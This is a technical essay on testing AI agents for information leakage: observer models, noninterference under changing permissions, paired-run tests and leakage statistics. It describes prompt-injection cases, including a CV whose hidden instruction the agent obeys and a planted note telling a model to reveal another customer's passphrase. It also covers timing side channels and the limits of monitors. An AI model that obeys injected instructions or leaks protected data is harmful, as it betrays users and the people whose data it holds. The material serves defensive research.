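In one example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. These bits measure sensitivity to small changes, not how much of a particular secret the output reveals. A passage about a deal could also score 82 bits, even though whether the deal exists is only one bit of information.

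A proof in Lean shows that, under certain smoothness assumptions, GIF does not underestimate the information flow for sufficiently small changes around one prompt. Noninterference requires comparing a week with a deal to a week without one, and the proof does not cover that comparison because the weeks differ by whole calendar entries. A policy that ignores weak influences on each output could also miss a secret that many outputs reveal together.

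In tests on three agent benchmarks, GIF found nearly all the harmful flows. Combined with a small language model that judged the flagged passages, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of GPT-5.5 at up to 81 times lower cost. Measurements on a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which could help operators who have no access to their model's internals. In the calendar case, GIF might show that "the deal is moving" depends strongly on both calendars, which could alert a reviewer to the combination even if the line would be allowed under the labels.

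## What the condition assumes about the observer

Noninterference compares what one observer sees in different runs. Goguen and Meseguer fixed that observer in advance as a user who receives a known list of outputs. An agent can gain a tool halfway through a task, share notes with another agent, or lose its memory when an operator clears its context. By the end of a run, it may no longer be the observer that was tested.

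The assumption of a fixed observer has six parts. In the table, the strict condition means probabilistic noninterference with strategies, or ordinary noninterference if the system is deterministic:

| What the observer … | How an agent can change it | Does a pass under the strict condition still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| can see | The agent gains a tool, a log or a clock | Not necessarily |
| may know | An operator grants or withdraws a permission | Not necessarily |
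| learns from others | Agents or sessions pool their notes | Not necessarily |
| remembers | The agent saves notes, or an operator clears its context | Yes, while permissions stay the same |
| knew beforehand | The model's training or an earlier task supplied related facts | Yes, unless the observer knows the system's random choices |
| can work out | An operator switches to a more capable model | Yes |

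A weaker criterion, such as a judge's opinion that no single output reveals the fact, depends on all six.

### Ordering observers by what they can tell apart

In *Active Supervisory Control for Opacity Preservation*, Gruska calls one observer stronger than another if any two runs that look the same to the stronger observer also look the same to the weaker one. Someone who reads the whole briefing is stronger than someone who reads only the first paragraph. Gruska proves that a system which hides a fact from one observer also hides it from every weaker observer. The result is about opacity, which requires only that each run where the fact is true looks the same as some run where it is false. Opacity therefore has the same weakness as nondeducibility, but the result also holds when probabilities are taken into account.

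Suppose that a rule f turns the stronger observer's view v into the weaker observer's view u. Then

P(u | h, l) = the sum of P(v | h, l) over every v with f(v) = u.

Under probabilistic noninterference, no term in this sum changes when the high input h changes, so the sum doesn't change either. The weaker observer cannot make the sum depend on h by choosing inputs cleverly, because the stronger observer could follow the same strategy.

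Forgetting follows such a rule, because if an agent loses the first half of its context, the full context determines what remains. Reasoning does too, whether it is a quick guess or a month of calculation by a better model. Under the strict condition, an observer's conclusions therefore also have the same probabilities with and without a deal.

Observers can also be weaker because they notice only some property of what they see. The survey *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (2013) describes attackers by the properties they can observe of public inputs and of public outputs. Suppose a program displays 2h + l, where h is a secret whole number and l is a public one. Someone who notices only whether the display is odd or even learns nothing about h, because 2h is always even. Someone who reads the number and knows l can calculate h. The program passes for the first observer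 and fails for the second, so passing for one observer does not guarantee passing for a stronger one.

### A view that grows

An agent that passes the test can fail it after gaining a new tool, as with the two tools that return r and r XOR s. An agent with only the first tool satisfies the condition exactly. If an operator adds the second tool mid-task, the agent can calculate s from the new result and the old one in its context. The operator therefore has to repeat the test with the old and new results together.

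Noninterference guarantees that better reasoning won't help an observer infer protected information from permitted outputs. This guarantee is less reassuring for an agent than for a passive reader, because it covers every strategy for using the tools in the test but not other tools. A more capable model may also be better at gaining access to those, for example by writing a program that contacts a service nobody listed as a tool.

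What a person can observe can also grow. Suppose an agent reads both calendars and correctly leaves the deal out of the briefing, and the recipient later gets permission to read the agent's logs to check its costs. The logs contain the note "these two are probably working on an acquisition". The recipient is now a different observer, although the briefing hasn't changed.

Designers of agent systems usually state what they assume an observer can see. In *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, the adversary knows the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and which models it uses, but cannot see what passes between the agent and the model at runtime. The adversary does see some effects of tool calls, such as the address the agent requests from a web server that the adversary controls. The theorem by Garby and colleagues covers an observer who sees all values labeled at or below a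 certain level, and no others. It therefore gives no protection against someone who can read a debugging log that copies a secret conversation.

The observer's view may also include information that nobody thinks of as a message. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) considers an attacker who runs a website and records which pages an agent requests, how many, in what order and when. The attacker doesn't know what the user asked and cannot see the agent's traffic to other sites, but can direct the agent to their website by planting a link on a page it reads. An observer who sees nothing of the run at the start can therefore gain a view of it partway through. Removing names from the agent's search queries would not change the timing or number of these requests.

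Response times can reveal a secret even if the text of every response is the same. Suppose a banker's calendar tool omits confidential meetings, and takes 20 milliseconds to answer when there is nothing to omit but 60 milliseconds when there is. An agent that only reads the answers cannot tell the two cases apart, but one that can run its own code can time the calls and find out whether the banker has confidential meetings. Gruska defines a timing attack as a case where a system is secure against an observer without a clock but insecure against the same observer with one.

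One remedy is to delay the fast answers. Gruska proves that delays alone are enough under certain conditions. One condition is that the component adding the delays can observe at least as much as the attacker. A component without information about the confidential meetings, or about the extra time the tool spends on them, could not determine which answers to delay. It could make every answer take 60 milliseconds, but that requires knowing that no answer takes longer.

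*PerMIT* (2026), which presents machine-checked theorems about agents' saved memory, explicitly excludes timing that an outside party measures. The theorems do cover a clock that the agent reads through a tool, because the system treats the reading like any other tool output. They also treat the memory store as unlimited. A real store has a quota, and an error message saying it was full would reveal how much untrusted material had been saved. *PerMIT* therefore requires operators to enforce the quota on untrusted material by silently deleting some of it.

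### Observers who pool what they see

Suppose that one session of an agent calls the tool that returns r, and another session calls the tool that returns r XOR s. Each session satisfies probabilistic noninterference exactly, no matter how long it runs. If both save their results to a shared memory store, the next session to read the store can calculate s. None of the sessions has to be malicious, since the store is meant for sharing notes.

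*On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case* (Woizekowski and van der Meyden, 2016) examines how to test systems in which several users might collude. The simplest method checks every pair of users between whom information must not flow. This can miss cases where someone learns about two others jointly, such as that one of two teams is working on a deal, but not which one. Goguen and Meseguer's definition avoids this by treating all the protected users as a group, but it still considers only one observer at a time.

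To cover collusion, the tester has to treat a group as a single observer who sees everything that any member sees. Researchers have disagreed about which groups to test. One common choice is to group each person with everybody who may pass information to that person. Suppose that interns may inform two teams of analysts, but neither team may inform the other. The tester then tests each team together with the interns, but never the two teams together. Woizekowski and van der Meyden instead propose testing every "cut", which is a division of the users into a high and a low group where nobody in the high group may inform anybody in the low group. One cut can put both teams and the interns in the low group and the managers above them in the high group.

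They also found that the common choice can give strange results when permissions change. Allowing another flow of information should never make a secure system insecure, because it removes a restriction. But if one team of analysts is newly allowed to inform the other, the method groups the two teams and tests their combined view for the first time, and the system may fail that test.

For a single restricted fact, the tester only needs to check one group: everyone who isn't allowed to know the fact. Their combined view includes everything any smaller group of them can see, so if the test passes for the whole group, it also passes for every smaller one. With several restricted facts, the tester needs a separate group for each, because a banker who is allowed to know about one deal might not be allowed to know about another.

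### Background knowledge and reasoning power

Halpern and O'Neill define secrecy in terms of an agent's local state, which contains everything the agent has access to. They use "agent" for any participant, human or not. The local state can include keys the agent had from the start, messages it has sent and received, and a clock reading. This definition is useful when the observer changes, because a new tool, a clock or a saved note becomes part of the local state.

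Halpern and O'Neill's strongest condition, total secrecy, requires that an agent can never use its own local state to rule out any possible local state of another agent. This is almost always too strict. Someone who knows that it is Friday can rule out every state that a banker could be in only on a Monday. Halpern and O'Neill therefore add two adjustments. One specifies which part of the state to protect, such as whether the banker is working on a deal. The other specifies what the observer may rule out, such as states from other days.

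Secrecy has a provably equivalent description in terms of facts. The banker's state is secret from the recipient if the recipient never knows any fact that depends only on the banker's state, apart from facts that are always true. A designer who cares only about certain facts could list them and require that the recipient never know any of them. To declassify a fact, the designer would remove it from the list. This closely matches the idea of a restricted fact, since "there is a deal" would be one entry.

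Knowledge in this sense includes every logical consequence of what the observer has seen, even those that would take centuries to calculate. Halpern and O'Neill suggest replacing it with algorithmic knowledge, which covers only what an observer can work out with the algorithm they have. The usual reason for this change is encryption. Sending a message encrypted with a public key violates the strict condition, because unlimited computing power could recover the contents. Under the algorithmic version, sending the message is secure as long as nobody can break the encryption in practice.

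Modelling the observer as a particular algorithm makes the criterion usable, but the result then depends on the algorithm. For encryption, researchers can at least estimate how much computation an attack needs. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how capable a model must be to recognise a deal from a set of calendar entries. The judge model in TOP-Bench decided whether each tool result supported a conclusion, and a stronger model might have found support where the judge found none.

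*AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts noninterference to agents by having an evaluator check a protected predicate (a yes-or-no property of the run) while allowing a specified amount of leakage. The evaluator is in effect an observer who notices only that property, so a pass is little evidence of what a recipient could infer from reading the whole output.

A criterion can also limit how confident the observer may become. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* describes a system that represents the questioner's beliefs about the secret as a probability distribution and decides from this estimate whether to answer. Suppose a rule of this kind allows an output if the observer's probability of a deal stays below 20 percent. A certain pattern of meetings is four times as likely with a deal as without one, and the initial probability is 5 percent. Different observers would reach different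 conclusions:

| Observer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| One session that sees the pattern | 5% | 17% |
| One session that sees the pattern but doesn't recognise it | 5% | 5% |
| Two sessions that pool two independent patterns of this kind | 5% | 46% |
| One session that has already read a rumour about a deal | 30% | 63% |

The rule would approve the pattern for the first observer, but that approval would be wrong for the last two. Under probabilistic noninterference, the pattern would be equally likely with and without a deal, so every probability in the last column would equal the one before it.

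The strict condition has one exception for background knowledge. *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies* (2011) uses encryption to illustrate it. An attacker who sees only the encrypted data learns nothing about the original, but an attacker who can also observe the key learns everything. The key says nothing about the data by itself, and the same is true of r in the example with the two tools. If b stands for what the observer knew beforehand, a pass remains valid as long as

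P(v | h, l, b) = P(v | h, l).

Rumours about the deal satisfy this equation because they don't help the observer predict the system's coin flips, but a note from last week that records r violates it. The tester should therefore count any knowledge of keys, random seeds or earlier coin flips as part of the view. Deterministic systems don't have this problem because they make no random choices.

### When permissions change

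While permissions stay fixed, the tester should assume that the observer never forgets. Halpern and O'Neill advise this because forgetting alone can make a system appear secure. Suppose an agent reads on Monday that the bank will sign a deal on Friday, and an operator clears its context on Wednesday. A daily check that covers only what the agent knows about that day's events would find no problem, because it would cover the deal only on Friday, after the agent has forgotten it.

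The advice fails if permissions can change. Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, showed that a program that is secure against an observer with perfect memory may be insecure against a weaker one. Their condition allows an observer to learn only what the current permissions allow at that moment. Let K be the set of secrets that fit what the observer remembers before an output, and K′ the corresponding set afterwards. Let E be the set of secrets that the observer may not tell apart from the true one under the current permissions. The condition is

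K′ ⊇ K ∩ E.

In other words, an output must not rule out a secret that the observer still considered possible and that the permissions protect.

Suppose the target of a takeover is one of three companies, A, B or C, and the true target is B. An agent has permission to know the target, and a tool tells it "B". The operator then withdraws the permission, but the tool returns "B" again a week later. Since the agent may no longer learn anything about the target, E contains all three companies. The result depends on what the agent remembers:

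| Agent | Possible targets before the second output | Possible targets after it | Does it learn something forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps notes | B | B | No |
| Had its context cleared | A, B, C | B | Yes |

The agent with notes passes because it already knows the target. The tool should have stopped returning the target, and only the test with the cleared agent detects this failure. The operator should also have deleted the notes, which neither test detects. An operator who looked only at the result for the agent with notes might wrongly conclude that keeping notes makes the system safer.

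Real agents fall between these extremes. Chong (2012), in *Language-based Information Security*, lists observers who remember everything, only the last few outputs, one particular output, or nothing. An agent whose context drops the oldest text as new text arrives resembles the observer who remembers only the last few outputs. Girrens and Wang's system hides the contents of saved results from the planning model. With label checks on, later requests still retrieved a required result in 89.9 percent of cases where one was available, so the model doesn't need to remember a result's contents to reuse it.

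Requiring security against observers with every possible kind of memory is too strict, because these include observers that *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) calls "wilfully stupid". *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (van Delft, Hunt and Sands, 2015) gives the example of a program that shows a secret bit while the observer has permission to see it, then always shows 2 after the permission ends. Suppose the observer remembers seeing a 1 but ignores a 0. Before the 2 arrives, an observer who saw 0 cannot tell whether there has been any output yet, so both values of the bit seem possible. When the 2 arrives and the observer has no memory of a 1, the observer learns that the bit was 0, even though the 2 appears in every run.

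Van Delft and colleagues solve this by assuming that every observer at least keeps count of the outputs. They also ignore anything the observer could infer from the number of outputs alone. They can then reasonably require security against all observers. The hardest observer to secure against remembers only the count. For deterministic programs, this means comparing two runs. If the current permissions forbid the observer to tell two secrets apart, the next output must be the same under both, even if earlier outputs differed. The program that always ends with 2 meets this condition, but the tool that repeats "B" does not. The method covers only observers who see a single channel, and van Delft and colleagues leave colluding observers to later work.

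Ahmadian and Balliu, in *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, argue that the real fault lies in withdrawing permission for something the observer already knows. They require

K ⊇ E

at all times, including the moment when permissions change. In the takeover example, the agent knows that the target is B when the operator withdraws permission, so K contains one company while E contains three. The check fails immediately, before the tool repeats anything. It also restores the usual order of observers. Someone who forgets considers at least as many secrets possible, so K can only grow, and a system that passes for an observer with perfect memory passes for the others too.

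Their condition also detects a case of inference by combination that Askarov and Chong's condition accepts. Alice and Bob both allow Eve to learn their salaries, but the program shows her only the average, 60,000. Alice then withdraws her permission, and the program shows Eve that Bob earns 50,000. Eve can calculate

2 × 60,000 − 50,000 = 70,000,

which is Alice's salary. Each output complied with the permissions at the time. Askarov and Chong's condition accepts the second output because Eve may learn Bob's salary, and the rest follows from what she already knew. Ahmadian and Balliu's condition fails when Alice withdraws her permission, because the average already reveals something about her salary. An agent that saved the average in its notes could make the same calculation months later.

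Eve still remembers the average after a check fails. Ahmadian and Balliu suggest replacing the new permissions with ones that allow what the observer already knows. They also define a forgetful observer, whose knowledge resets whenever permissions change, for cases such as a film subscription. A former subscriber may remember the film, but the service should still refuse to play it again. They note that for people, this forgetting is only a modelling device. For an agent, it can be an accurate description if the operator deletes the agent's context and notes and no copy survives elsewhere.

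Suppose an agent obtained some of the banker's data while it had permission, and now passes it to a recipient who may receive information from the agent but not directly from the banker. Eggert and van der Meyden object that Askarov and Chong's definitions count this as a violation because the recipient learns something new about the banker. They think a policy that deliberately allows release through an intermediary should permit the transfer.

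### Is the strongest plausible observer enough?

A tester might try to avoid these difficulties by choosing the strongest observer who could plausibly exist. This is a good strategy when permissions are fixed and the tester uses the strict condition, because a system that passes for this observer also passes for every weaker one. The tester can give the observer perfect memory and the combined view of everyone who is not permitted to know the fact, including timings and logs. The tester doesn't need to assume anything about the observer's intelligence.

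However, there may be no strongest individual observer. The recipient of a briefing reads its text but may not know how long the agent took to write it. A network operator may see the timing and size of encrypted messages but not the text. Neither is stronger than the other in Gruska's sense. Only an imaginary observer with both views is stronger than both, and a system can fail for this observer while being secure against each of the real ones. This failure matters if the recipient and the network operator might cooperate. Otherwise, it may lead the organisation to reject a system that was safe to use.

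The test becomes useless if the observer is too strong. *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies* points out that no system can satisfy a policy against an attacker who can see the protected data. The office with open calendars is close to this case, so a tester comparing two agents there needs a weaker observer, such as a client who receives the briefing but cannot open the calendars.

If permissions change during the period the test covers, an observer with perfect memory isn't always the most demanding one under Askarov and Chong's condition, so the tester should also include an agent that starts with an empty context after each change. Under Ahmadian and Balliu's condition, this extra agent is unnecessary, but many ordinary withdrawals of permission will fail the test.

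When a criterion relies on a judge or a simulated attacker, even the strongest one available today gives only a lower bound on what a later observer could infer. The outputs may remain in a mailbox or a search company's records for years, and a better model could then read them together with documents that did not exist at the time of the test.

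## Running the test on an agent

Once a tester has chosen an observer, testing for noninterference means comparing the briefing the agent wrote in a week with a deal to the one it would have written in a week without a deal. The log of the run that raised the suspicion doesn't show the second briefing, even if it contains every calendar entry the agent read, every note it made, and the briefing with the line "the deal is moving".

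### Why one log cannot settle the matter

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) distinguish trace properties, which are requirements on single runs, from hyperproperties, which are requirements on sets of runs. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, so an auditor can check each log separately and point to the one that breaks the rule. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible. Removing some of a system's possible runs can break a hyperproperty, though never a trace property. Making an agent's wording less random can remove possible runs, so an operator who does this after testing should test the agent again.

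*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy hour is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same hour is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so neither offer looks wrong by itself. But if the assistant is deterministic, the two runs together prove that the reason for the busy hour affected the offer.

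They also prove that no monitor can detect a violation from one run without raising false alarms. A violation requires two runs that agree on everything the assistant may use but differ in what it discloses. Any single run satisfies the condition because it can't differ from itself, so a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm. A monitor could instead block every message after the assistant has read something confidential, but it would also block harmless ones.

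In an illustrative experiment, nine language models judged the assistant's actions one by one. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked at least one action in three trials. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the pair every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. Comparing two slot numbers is easy, so the experiment mainly confirms that the models lacked the necessary information when they judged actions one by one.

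If the assistant samples its text, even two runs cannot establish a leak, because it may have picked slots 10 and 11 by chance. Pandey and colleagues show that any given output could have come from either a secure agent or a leaking one, and that no finite number of runs can always tell the two apart. *PACE* also states that a finite sample cannot conclusively establish a violation of the probabilistic condition. But a large enough sample can make chance a very unlikely explanation.

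An investigator can answer a narrower question from a single log if it records where data came from. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers one agent that reads a confidential deal room and another that sends messages to a trading desk. An investigator cannot tell from a list of permitted actions alone whether information passed between them. If the log also records how confidential each source is and what each message derives from, the investigator can trace material from the deal room to the desk. Janssen notes that this fails if the record of sources is lost when material is summarized.

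### The procedure for the calendar case

A paired-run test runs the agent repeatedly with and without the deal, keeps everything else equal, and compares what the observer sees:

1. State the restricted fact and the observer. Here, the fact is whether there is a deal, and the observer is a client who receives the briefing but cannot open the calendars.
2. Build two consistent worlds. In one, the banker and the legal team meet four times under a code name, and their emails, travel and room bookings fit this. In the other, there is no deal and the same people do other work. The request, the date and all unrelated files are identical.
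3. Decide which differences the policy allows. If the client may know when the banker is busy, the banker must be busy at the same hours in both worlds.
4. Run the agent many times in each world, in random order, and restore its memory to the same starting state before each run.
5. Record the answers, search queries, tool arguments and refusals, with the time of each. Then keep only what the chosen observer can see.
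6. Give each view to a separate guesser, which has to say which world produced it.

The second step takes the most work. An agent that notices the code name may open a file or search for a company that the tester did not expect, so the simulated office must respond sensibly to any tool call. A list of stored results would prevent the agent from following up on what it found.

For the third step, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) offers an alternative to writing a release policy. It compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions hidden in emails or web pages. A leak counts against the agent only if no attacker input would make the reference agent reveal the same thing. This works well for prompt injection, but it doesn't help with the briefing. Nobody has attacked the agent there, so the reference agent would also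 write "the deal is moving".

Dongol also shows why the record must include times. In one example, Alice approves the exact text of a reply before her agent sends it. An attacker's email tells the agent to send private data instead, and a monitor blocks that message unless the data is identical to the approved reply. The attacker receives one message with the same text whether or not the data matches the reply. But the message leaves one step earlier if they match, so an attacker with a clock learns that they do.

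The guesser can be a language model or a simple program that counts words or measures delays. The tester should give it labelled views from both worlds to practise on, because a real observer may have seen earlier briefings and learned how the deals turned out. The tester can try several guessers on these practice views, but should then choose one and score it on new views. Ideally, the new views should come from new offices, so that the guesser can't succeed by memorising details of the old ones.

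### From guesses to a measure of leakage

Suppose the tester runs the agent 400 times, with 200 runs in each world, and gets these results:

| World | Guesser answers "deal" | Guesser answers "no deal" |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | 140 | 60 |
| No deal | 80 | 120 |

The guesser is right in 140 + 120 = 260 cases, or 65 percent. The 95 percent interval is

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400) ≈ 0.65 ± 0.05,

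or about 60 to 70 percent. Someone guessing at random would be right about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 10. The probability of getting at least 260 right by luck is about one in a billion, so the briefing almost certainly depends on which world the agent is in.

The guesser's advantage over chance is the difference between how often it answers "deal" in the two worlds:

140/200 − 80/200 = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

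An advantage of 0 means the guesser does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. *AgentSecBench* instead defines leakage advantage as the absolute difference between the accuracy and one half, which would be 0.15 here, so readers should check the scale before comparing studies. On the 0-to-1 scale, the best possible guesser's advantage is found by taking the absolute difference between each view's probabilities in the two worlds, adding these differences up, and halving the total. Any particular guesser's advantage gives only a lower bound on this maximum.

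With an advantage of 0.30, the client learns only a little from one briefing. The answer "deal" is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 times as likely with a deal as without one. If 5 percent of weeks have a deal, one such answer raises the probability to about 8.4 percent. But deals can last for months. If five briefings about the same deal each led to the answer "deal", and their random variations were independent, the probability would rise to about 46 percent. If the client receives a briefing every week, each run should therefore cover several weeks.

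The interval also describes only the worlds that the tester built. If the tester runs the agent 200 times in each of two versions of one office, the tester learns a lot about that office but little about others. It would be better to divide the 400 runs among 40 pairs of worlds, with five runs in each world, and calculate the interval from one result per pair. Treating all 400 runs as independent could make the result look more precise than it is.

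### What a failed guesser leaves open

If the guesser is right in 200 of 400 cases, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy is about 45 to 55 percent, so its true advantage could still be as high as 0.10. A tester who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of a needs roughly 8/a² runs, which is about 90 runs for an advantage of 0.30, 800 for 0.10 and 20,000 for 0.02.

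More runs cannot make up for a poor guesser. If the agent always lists the legal team first in weeks with a deal, a guesser that only counts words will perform at chance however many briefings it sees, but a client could learn to infer a deal from the order.

A serious leak can also be too rare to show up in the guesser's accuracy. Suppose the agent writes "the deal is moving" in two of the 200 runs with a deal and in none of the 200 without, and the briefings are otherwise equally likely in both worlds. A guesser that recognises the line and guesses at random on the rest will be right in about 201 of the 400 runs. That score is indistinguishable from chance, but a client who receives either of those two briefings learns that there is a deal. The tester should therefore also count obviously revealing lines in each world.

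If no such line appears in 300 independent runs, the rate may still be about 1 percent, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If an event never occurs in n independent runs, the 95 percent upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n. For 300 runs, that limit is about 1 percent, because an event with a true rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of never appearing in that many runs. At that rate, an agent that writes 1,000 briefings a year would reveal the deal in about ten of them.

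Published tests often have fewer runs. In the evaluation of *PACE*, an adaptive search for attacks failed on all 30 targets. If these were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The search also aimed to make the agent act beyond its authority, so its failure is weak evidence about what an observer could infer.

Pandey and colleagues used a paired design to test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task. They kept the free hours the same, varied only the hidden reason for a busy hour, and mixed runs from the two conditions. They also required the agent to share times in most runs, because an agent that refused every request would also show no difference. They found no leak in 80 runs, which gives an upper limit of 3.7 percent. This figure is best read as a limit on how often the agent offers unusual slots, because a single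 run cannot be a leak of this kind.

### Differences that give the answer away

Their first analysis showed a significant signal that was stable across random seeds. When they read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. The signal came from a program that counted a particular word, and the agent's phrasing happened to differ between the conditions. Their policy covers which slots the agent offers, any reason it gives, how detailed the answer is and who receives it, but not its phrasing, so they classified the signal as a false positive.

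This is reasonable if the difference in phrasing was an accident of the experiment. But if the hidden reason caused the agent to phrase its message differently, a recipient could infer the reason from the phrasing, and the strict condition would count this as a leak. To investigate, the tester can rewrite both worlds in several ways and check whether the difference remains.

Artificial offices can easily contain such clues. If one script writes the calendars with a deal and another writes those without, the guesser may learn to recognise the scripts. To check for this, the tester can use the deal script to create some offices with a harmless project, such as an office move, instead of a deal. If the guesser can distinguish these from the ordinary offices without a deal, at least part of its success comes from something other than the deal. The tester should also vary the code names, so that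 the guesser doesn't learn that "Falcon" means a deal.

Removing too many differences between the two worlds is also a mistake. A real deal may make the banker work late, cancel a holiday and travel to another city. If the tester gives the banker the same schedule in both worlds, the test cannot detect an agent that reveals the deal through that schedule. The worlds should agree on these details only if the policy lets the client know them.

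### Observers who adapt, and rare triggers

A client who reads that the banker is travelling may ask where, so the tester can add a simulated client that chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. The simulated client must follow the same rule in both worlds and not be told which world it is in. The guesser then receives the whole conversation. The tester can search for revealing questioning strategies in practice worlds and use the best one in new worlds, but a pass covers only the strategies the tester tried.

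Some leaks appear only in unusual circumstances, such as when the banker cancels a meeting just after the agent has saved a note about it. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues studied how to find rare failures in simple machines that track secret data with labels. They used a tool called QuickCheck to generate pairs of random programs that differed only in their secret numbers, run both programs in each pair, and check whether their public results matched.

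In one failure, a four-instruction program stored the public number 1 at an address given by a secret number, which was 0 in one version and 1 in the other. The position of the 1 in public memory therefore depended on the secret. Marking the stored number as secret did not solve the problem, because the position of the mark then revealed the address. The no-sensitive-upgrade check, which LLMbda also uses, solved it.

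The way QuickCheck generated the programs and the exact form of the condition it checked both greatly affected how quickly it found such bugs. Checking the unwinding conditions on single steps could be much more effective than comparing only the final results. With their best methods, Hriţcu and colleagues quickly found simple counterexamples for more than 45 bugs.

Someone testing an agent could likewise start runs with last week's notes already in memory, or with the agent about to write the briefing, instead of waiting for a rare situation to develop. Such a run may begin from a state that the agent would never reach, so the tester should try to reproduce any leak from an ordinary start. Hriţcu and colleagues also reduced each failing program to a small example. A tester can similarly remove calendar entries from a failing pair of worlds until the difference disappears, which shows which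 entries the leak depends on. This takes much more computation with an agent, because each reduced pair needs many runs rather than two.

### Secrets nobody thought to vary

If the tester varies only the deal, the test doesn't show whether the agent reveals other secrets. The agent might reveal planned redundancies in every briefing, but the briefings will still match if both worlds contain the same redundancies.

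Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, describe a similar problem with monitors that record only when an agent reads and sends emails. Such a monitor will miss a password the agent leaks between reading and sending. Their overview of specifications for agents suggests that paired tests are still unusual. Rules about labels and permissions are common in the work they surveyed, but they found no rule requiring an agent's output to be independent of content from an unreliable source.

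The tester can cover more secrets without many more runs by varying several facts independently, though someone still has to list those facts. If each of ten facts is present or absent at random in every run, 400 runs provide about 200 with and 200 without each fact. For each view, the guesser makes ten guesses, one per fact. The tester needs a stricter threshold, because ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

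### Existing tests with a known secret

*AgentSecBench*, from May 2026, comes fairly close to a paired-run test. It requires that the probability of a violation differ by at most a small amount ε between any two pieces of untrusted material with the same permitted leakage. The benchmark compares attacks with harmless versions of the same tasks, in 576 runs with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B.

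In one group of tasks, the user asks about one customer's records. The attack adds a record with another customer's passphrase and a note telling the model to reveal it. Without a defence, the models revealed the passphrase in 3 of 16 attack runs. When markers around the records told them to treat the contents as data, they revealed it in 9 of 16. When a program removed the other customer's records first, they revealed it in 0 of 16. That result alone is consistent with a true rate of up to 17 percent, so the better evidence for this defence is that the models never saw the passphrase.

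The harmless version of each task leaves out both the passphrase and the malicious note, so the two versions differ in more than the secret. The benchmark also counts only exact copies of the passphrase, so it mainly measures whether an attack works. A stricter test would keep the note in both versions and change only the passphrase.

In an earlier study, *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) placed a secret string in an agent's email, notes, calendar or cloud storage, and also counted a leak if an exact copy appeared in a message the attacker could see. They tested ten agents with 20 combinations of tools and 14 attacks, and every agent was vulnerable to at least one attack. Moving the secret from the model's instructions to a tool raised the leak rate from 14.6 to 20.3 percent for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and from 22.4 to 63.0 percent for the larger one. These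 models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

When Evertz and colleagues tested models without tools, the secret was a random four-digit number. A four-digit number unrelated to the secret would match it only once in 10,000 cases, so a single match is strong evidence of a leak. Because the secret is random, a match provides much of the evidence that a second run with a different secret would. The absence of a match proves much less, and if the secret is that a deal exists, there is no unique string to search for.

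### Audits of single runs

Other audits check rules that a single run can break. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent based on Qwen3-30B a limit on how much calendar information it could share in total. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose still let through 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures let through none and blocked none of 60 harmless runs. A monitor can therefore enforce a cumulative limit using the log of a single run.

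*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents read. For each of 1,182 cases, the researchers determined in advance the least information the task required, then checked whether the agent's tools returned sensitive data beyond it. They did so at rates ranging from 6.77 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.95 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. An organisation can use such an audit to stop agents from collecting unnecessary data, which also leaves them with less to combine. But the audit does not measure what an agent's output reveals, because an agent can reveal the deal after reading only the two calendars it needs, and can also read too much without revealing anything.

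Some of Zhang and colleagues' cases involve inference, such as one in which an agent unnecessarily retrieves a customer's purchases and could infer from them that she is pregnant. After each task, they switched off the tools and asked the agent a question about the sensitive fact. GPT-4.1 disclosed the fact in 37.48 percent of all cases, but the audit found that it had read unnecessary sensitive data in only 27.75 percent. So in at least 9.7 percent of cases, it disclosed the fact although the audit had found no such data. It may have inferred the fact from information it needed for the task, or guessed. Running the same case with a customer who is not pregnant, and whose purchases reflect that, would help to distinguish inference from guessing.
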